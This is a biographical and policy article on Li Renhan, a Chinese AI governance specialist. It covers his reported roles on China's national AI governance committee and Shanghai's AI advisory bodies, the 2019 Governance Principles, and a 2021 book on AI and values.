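# Li Renhan (李仁涵): career and reported roles in Chinese and Shanghai AI governance

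## Li Renhan's career and reported seat on the national AI governance committee

Li Renhan (李仁涵) is a Chinese specialist in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) who worked at Shanghai University and in 2019 sat on a national expert committee on AI governance. The committee belongs to China's Ministry of Science and Technology and drew up the country's 2019 principles for "responsible AI". Little public information about Li is available. Three records, from 2018, 2019 and 2021, link the name to two universities in Shanghai, but none gives Li's education, field of training or career before 2018.

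### Posts from 2018 to 2021

In April 2018, Li was President of the Shanghai University Strategic Research Institute, according to a short news item, *Li Renhan Visits Shanghai Academy* (Xiang, 2018). On April 18, Li visited the academy, which publishes through the university's website, and discussed how to build think tanks, college education and academic research with its executive vice president, Zhao Kebin.

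Xiang attributes the views in the item to the people at the meeting as a group, so none of them can safely be credited to Li himself. The group worried that print was too slow a way to get think tanks' ideas to government, and wanted in-depth reports that would influence official decisions. AI came up once, in a list of research topics that included making Shanghai "a highland of artificial intelligence", the business environment, the integration of the Yangtze River Delta and rural revival. This suggests that Li's job was in general policy research, with AI as one topic among several.

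Fourteen months later, Li's name appears on a list of the national committee's members. New America's *Translation* (2019), a post in which the Washington think tank introduces and translates the committee's principles, lists him as "Li Renhan (李仁涵), Shanghai University". Xiang's English-language item doesn't give the name in Chinese characters, but the romanised name and the university both match, and the institute's work included AI policy, so it is reasonable to treat the two as one person.

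The third record is harder to link to the others. In *Shanghai Jiao Tong University Press releases new book on AI*, published on China Daily's English site in July 2021, Cao (2021) quoted a Li Renhan who was chief advisor of the Institute of Artificial Intelligence at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a different institution, and one of the editors of a book on AI and values. The article gave the name only in Latin letters, which different Chinese names can share. This is probably the committee member, since the city and subject both fit, but that is an inference. If it is right, Li may have changed universities between 2019 and 2021 or held both positions at once, and the title of chief advisor is compatible with either.

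### The national governance committee

The committee's full name is the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会). "New generation" comes from the AI development plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in 2017. The ministry established the committee in March 2019, according to its chair, Xue Lan, then dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. Xue said its job was to work out which AI governance policies to recommend, and to find subjects on which China could cooperate with other countries.

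According to the introduction to the Chinese text of the principles, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the office for carrying out the 2017 plan set up the committee to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI and to promote its governance worldwide. The founder is slightly different in this account, but the two are easy to reconcile because the ministry led the plan.

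New America names seven members as of June 17, 2019:

| Member | Affiliation in June 2019 |
|---|---|
| Xue Lan (chair) | Tsinghua University |
| Li Renhan | Shanghai University |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University |
| Gao Qiqi | East China University of Political Science and Law |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Zhou Bowen | JD.com, an online retailer |
| Yin Qi | Megvii Technology, an AI company |

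Li's name comes second, after the chair's. New America gives only Xue a title within the committee, so the order of names does not establish that Li is vice-chair.

The number of committee members is uncertain. A biography of Gao Qiqi on the website of Donner, a Dutch bookseller, calls Gao "one of the eight members". An eighth person may have joined after June 2019, or New America's list may have left one out. The biography is undated and names no other members, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Li is on New America's list, so the discrepancy doesn't affect Li's seat.

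June 17, 2019 is the only date on which a published list shows Li as a member. Li was probably appointed when the committee was founded in March, but the list does not establish this. The only evidence for a later period concerns a colleague, Zeng Yi. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page listing Zeng's appointments, gives Zeng's membership as "2019-", with no end date, and SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, still placed Zeng on the committee in April 2025. The committee therefore seems to have outlasted its first project by some years, but it is unknown whether Li stayed on it.

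### The Governance Principles

That first project was the Governance Principles, which the committee published on June 17, 2019. Drafting them was its main work for the year. According to the Chinese introduction, the process included an online call for suggestions, repeated expert discussions and consultation with various parties. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist who was not on the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

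The committee signed the principles collectively, and neither the Chinese introduction nor New America names an individual drafter. Li belonged to the committee and may well have worked on the principles, but there is no basis for crediting Li with any particular provision or for reading them as a statement of Li's own views.

The eight principles are:

- harmony and friendliness
- fairness and justice
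- inclusivity and sharing
- respect for privacy
- security and controllability
- shared responsibility
- open collaboration
- agile governance

They apply to all "parties related to AI development", a phrase broad enough to cover companies, researchers, users and government departments. On fairness, the committee wanted bias and discrimination removed at every stage, from data acquisition and algorithm design to the finished application. On privacy, it called for limits on the collection, storage, processing and use of personal information, and for better ways for people to withdraw consent. On security, it wanted AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" to become auditable and traceable.

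The committee asked for an accountability mechanism that would spell out the duties of AI developers, users and recipients, and for people to be told about possible risks when an AI system is in use. Under agile governance, it also asked for continuing research into the potential dangers of more advanced AI in the future, although most of the document concerns the products and services of the time.

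New America translates 尊重人类权益 as "respecting human rights", but the Chinese phrase is closer to respecting people's "rights and interests", which is broader and less pointed. At the end of the last principle, its translation has AI moving in a direction "beneficial to society", while the committee's Chinese text has "beneficial to humanity" (有利于人类). Readers who rely on the translation alone could misjudge the committee's emphasis on human rights or long-term risk.

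The Governance Principles are guidance. They state what the parties "should" do and require them to obey existing law, but they set no penalties, deadlines or technical thresholds and assign no agency to check compliance. An "accountability mechanism", for instance, could mean an internal company procedure or a legal liability regime. The committee's role in 2019 was therefore to advise the ministry and set out general expectations for AI, and the principles gave its members no regulatory power.

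In 2021 the committee issued a second document, the Ethical Norms (新一代人工智能伦理规范), for people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. Li's membership in June 2019 is not evidence that Li helped write it.

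## Li Renhan's reported work in Shanghai: the AI strategy committee and a book on values

Li's role in Shanghai's own AI policy is harder to establish than Li's seat on the national committee. No known membership list or press report lists Li as a member of the expert committee that advises the city government on AI strategy (上海市人工智能战略咨询专家委员会). Li was one of the editors of *Artificial Intelligence and Values*, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University Press published in July 2021.

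### The Shanghai strategy committee

The strategy committee advises the city government on "major strategies and major decisions" for the AI industry, under Article 7 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Its members are experts from universities, research institutions, companies and other organisations. The regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2022, give the committee no power to make or enforce rules. Under Articles 5 and 6, the city government leads work on the industry, and its economy and informatization department handles planning and coordination.

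Article 7 is a single sentence that sets no number of members, term of office or appointment procedure. The full Chinese text does not require the city to publish the members' names. Li would have met the description of an eligible expert through his university posts, but so would many other academics in Shanghai.

The committee, which is older than the regulations, met on January 15, 2019, according to *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019), an account by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, the department in charge of the industry. Its director was Xu Kuangdi, a former vice chairman of China's top political advisory body, and its deputy director was Pan Yunhe, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

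The meeting was mainly about growth. Wu Qing, a vice mayor, asked the experts to concentrate on speeding up AI development in the city and on that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts annually. Xu put China second in the world in AI, behind the United States, and said Shanghai was well placed to develop further. The experts' advice covered four areas:

- **Research:** build innovation centres and public platforms, and support talent and start-ups.
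- **Applications:** set up demonstration areas for smart-city technology and manufacturing, make wider use of 5G, and combine AI with connected devices.
- **Training:** encourage universities to open AI colleges and create AI disciplines.
- **International exchange:** hold WAIC 2019 "at a higher level" and host more academic conferences.

The commission credits this advice to the experts as a group. Its summary includes nothing about ethics, safety or regulation, so the agenda that day differed from the governance work that the national committee took up two months later.

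The account names 16 people who attended, and Li is not among them. His absence does not rule out membership of the strategy committee, because the commission presents the list as a selection. Even a mention of Li would not have proved membership, since the list mixes officials, company founders and academics and gives only Xu and Pan a title on the committee. It includes senior figures from Donghua, Tongji and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities but nobody from Shanghai University, Li's institution.

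Zhou Bowen of JD.com was one of the guests at the January meeting, and five months later New America listed both Zhou and Li on the national committee. This overlap between the two groups makes a Shanghai role for Li plausible but is not evidence of one.

Accounts of later meetings do not settle the matter. The commission reported in *Experts gave advice on accelerating the construction of artificial intelligence highlands* (2019) that experts on AI strategy met Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary, on August 28, 2019, shortly before WAIC opened. The strategy committee held a special meeting on February 26, 2022, in Lingang, a development area in Shanghai. The commission's account, *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022), names the officials who attended but refers to the advisers only as "several Expert Committee members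 and invited experts".

A Shanghai Jiao Tong University profile lists the chief scientist of the university's AI institute as a member of the strategy committee. Li was chief advisor of what appears to be the same institute in 2021, but no known profile lists Li as a committee member.

### The security and ethics committees

Shanghai has also provided for two other expert committees whose subjects are closer to Li's. Their names are easily confused with the strategy committee's, especially in English, because the city's translations vary. No known source lists Li as a member of either.

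| Committee | Origin | Leaders named | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy committee | Active by January 2019; in the regulations from October 2022 | Xu Kuangdi, director; Pan Yunhe, deputy director (2019) | Advice on AI strategy and major decisions |
| Security committee | July 2019 | He Jifeng, director; Jiang Changjun, deputy director | Advice on the security of the AI industry |
| Ethics committee | Required by the 2022 regulations | None in the regulations | Ethical guidelines, risk assessment and advice |

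The city established the security committee on July 2, 2019 "on the basis of" the strategy committee, according to the commission's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). The security committee's director, He Jifeng, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The deputy director, Jiang Changjun, was president of Donghua University and had attended the strategy committee's January meeting.

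"On the basis of" could mean that the new committee took members from the old one, or only that it built on the old one's work. So even proof that Li sat on the strategy committee would not show that Li sat on the security committee.

At its first meeting, the security committee issued an initiative with eight aims: facing the future, putting people first, clear responsibilities, privacy protection, fair algorithms, transparent supervision, peaceful use and open cooperation. The commission says the initiative drew on existing agreement about AI security in China and abroad, but gives no definitions or measures for the aims. The committee also invited companies, universities and international organisations to submit case studies and papers on AI security, and planned to announce the results at WAIC.

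The initiative came 15 days after the Governance Principles. Privacy, fairness, responsibility and open cooperation appear in both, but "peaceful use" is not among the national headings. The shared themes were common in statements on AI ethics at the time, and the commission does not name the initiative's drafters, so the similarities are not evidence of Li's influence.

The ethics committee has the most detailed remit of the three committees. Under Article 66 of the Chinese text, it organises the drafting of ethical guidelines, guides research on AI ethics, encourages companies to set up their own systems for ethics and safety, and assesses the risks of AI in fields such as health and public safety. It also advises government departments and educates the public. Its role is still mainly advisory, since Article 65 requires compliance reviews for high-risk AI products but leaves the detailed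 rules to the city government. A specialist in AI ethics would fit most naturally on this committee, but the regulations do not name its members.

### *Artificial Intelligence and Values*

The book came out on July 6, 2021. Cao credits Li as an editor but does not name the other editors or attribute any chapter to Li. The article gives the English title both with and without "and", so it is unclear whether either version is the publisher's own.

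According to Cao's summary, the book argues that AI needs global cooperation, which countries should pursue by "seeking common ground while reserving differences", and that AI should develop in line with human values, put people first and help to build "a community with a shared future for mankind". The first phrase is a long-standing formula of Chinese diplomacy and the second is a slogan closely associated with Xi Jinping, so the book's position, at least in this summary, is close to official language on international relations.

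The approach lets governments that disagree about free speech or surveillance work together on technical standards or accident prevention without first having to persuade each other. It is less helpful when a single AI system has to follow a single rule. If two countries disagree about whether a chatbot may answer a political question, its developer has to choose one country's rule or build two versions. The summary gives no method for settling such a case and does not explain who decides which values count as human ones.

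Li's only known public statement on AI comes from the same article. Li told Cao that understanding how people apply AI, and accurately assessing "its impact on the social moral value system", would be an important way to help the technology develop rapidly. Li did not discuss what should happen if an assessment found serious harm, in which case ethics and rapid development would conflict. But this was a short comment for a book launch, and it would be unfair to read it as Li's full position.

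The article also quotes Jin Yaohui, the institute's chief engineer, who argued that open data licences clarify the rights and responsibilities of the parties who share data. Nothing connects that argument to Li, and Cao does not describe Jin as an editor of the book.

There is no known record of a WAIC talk by Li or of any statement from 2025 or 2026. Li's views may have changed since 2021, particularly as AI systems have become far more capable.

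### Disagreement about human values

There is also no known review of the book. However, some other research suggests that the book's claim that AI should accord with human values is harder to apply than it sounds.

People in the same country can differ over which values matter. In *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng used a statistical model to measure how sensitive the public was to different ethical issues in AI. People were most sensitive to transparency, followed by fair algorithms, job security and responsibility for harm. They paid little attention to information security and ecological damage. Sensitivity differed significantly by age and education, but not by sex or occupation.

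A government would therefore have to find "common ground" at home as well as abroad. But designers can't simply use the ranking as a list of priorities, because a survey of this kind captures what people notice, and a problem may be serious even if few people have noticed it. Information security is a good example, since Shanghai thought the security of the AI industry important enough to give it its own committee.

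People can also agree on words but disagree about what they mean. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an analysis by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, argues that the Governance Principles' reference to "human rights" does not imply support for liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" puts collective wellbeing, as the Communist Party defines it, ahead of individual freedoms.

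The first of these readings is persuasive because the Chinese wording is less pointed. MERICS is more speculative, and more cautious, when it suggests that "harmony" between people and machines may be meant to prepare society for more monitoring. MERICS criticises the national principles, not Li's book, but "human values" is open to the same criticism because two governments could endorse the phrase and expect quite different behaviour from an AI system.

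In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, the Chinese philosophers Sun and Wang object to the very goal of "value alignment", the attempt to keep AI systems consistent with human values by technical means. They think it is too centred on humans and too quick to treat AI as a mere tool. They argue that AI can also shape people's values, in three stages they call value deception, the transfer of sovereignty and reverse colonisation. They propose treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance.

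In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia likewise proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

Li's comment also concerns AI's effect on people's moral values. Li treated that effect as something to assess, whereas Sun and Wang see it as a danger that current alignment methods cannot remove. Their warning deserves attention even from readers who reject their remedy, because people may well adopt values from systems they use every day. But "mutual recognition" seems to require that AI systems have a standing or interests of their own, which is much more contested than anything in Cao's summary of the book.

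Shanghai's 2022 regulations address values more concretely, although there is no sign that the book influenced them. Article 67 of the Chinese text prohibits products that discriminate against users by ethnicity, sex, age, occupation or religion, as well as algorithmic price discrimination. Article 70 requires providers of smart public services to offer alternatives where older people, disabled people and other groups need them. A company can check its product against rules like these more easily than against "human values". But Article 67 ends with a general ban on conduct that violates "public order and good morals" (公序良俗), which still requires officials to decide whose morals apply.
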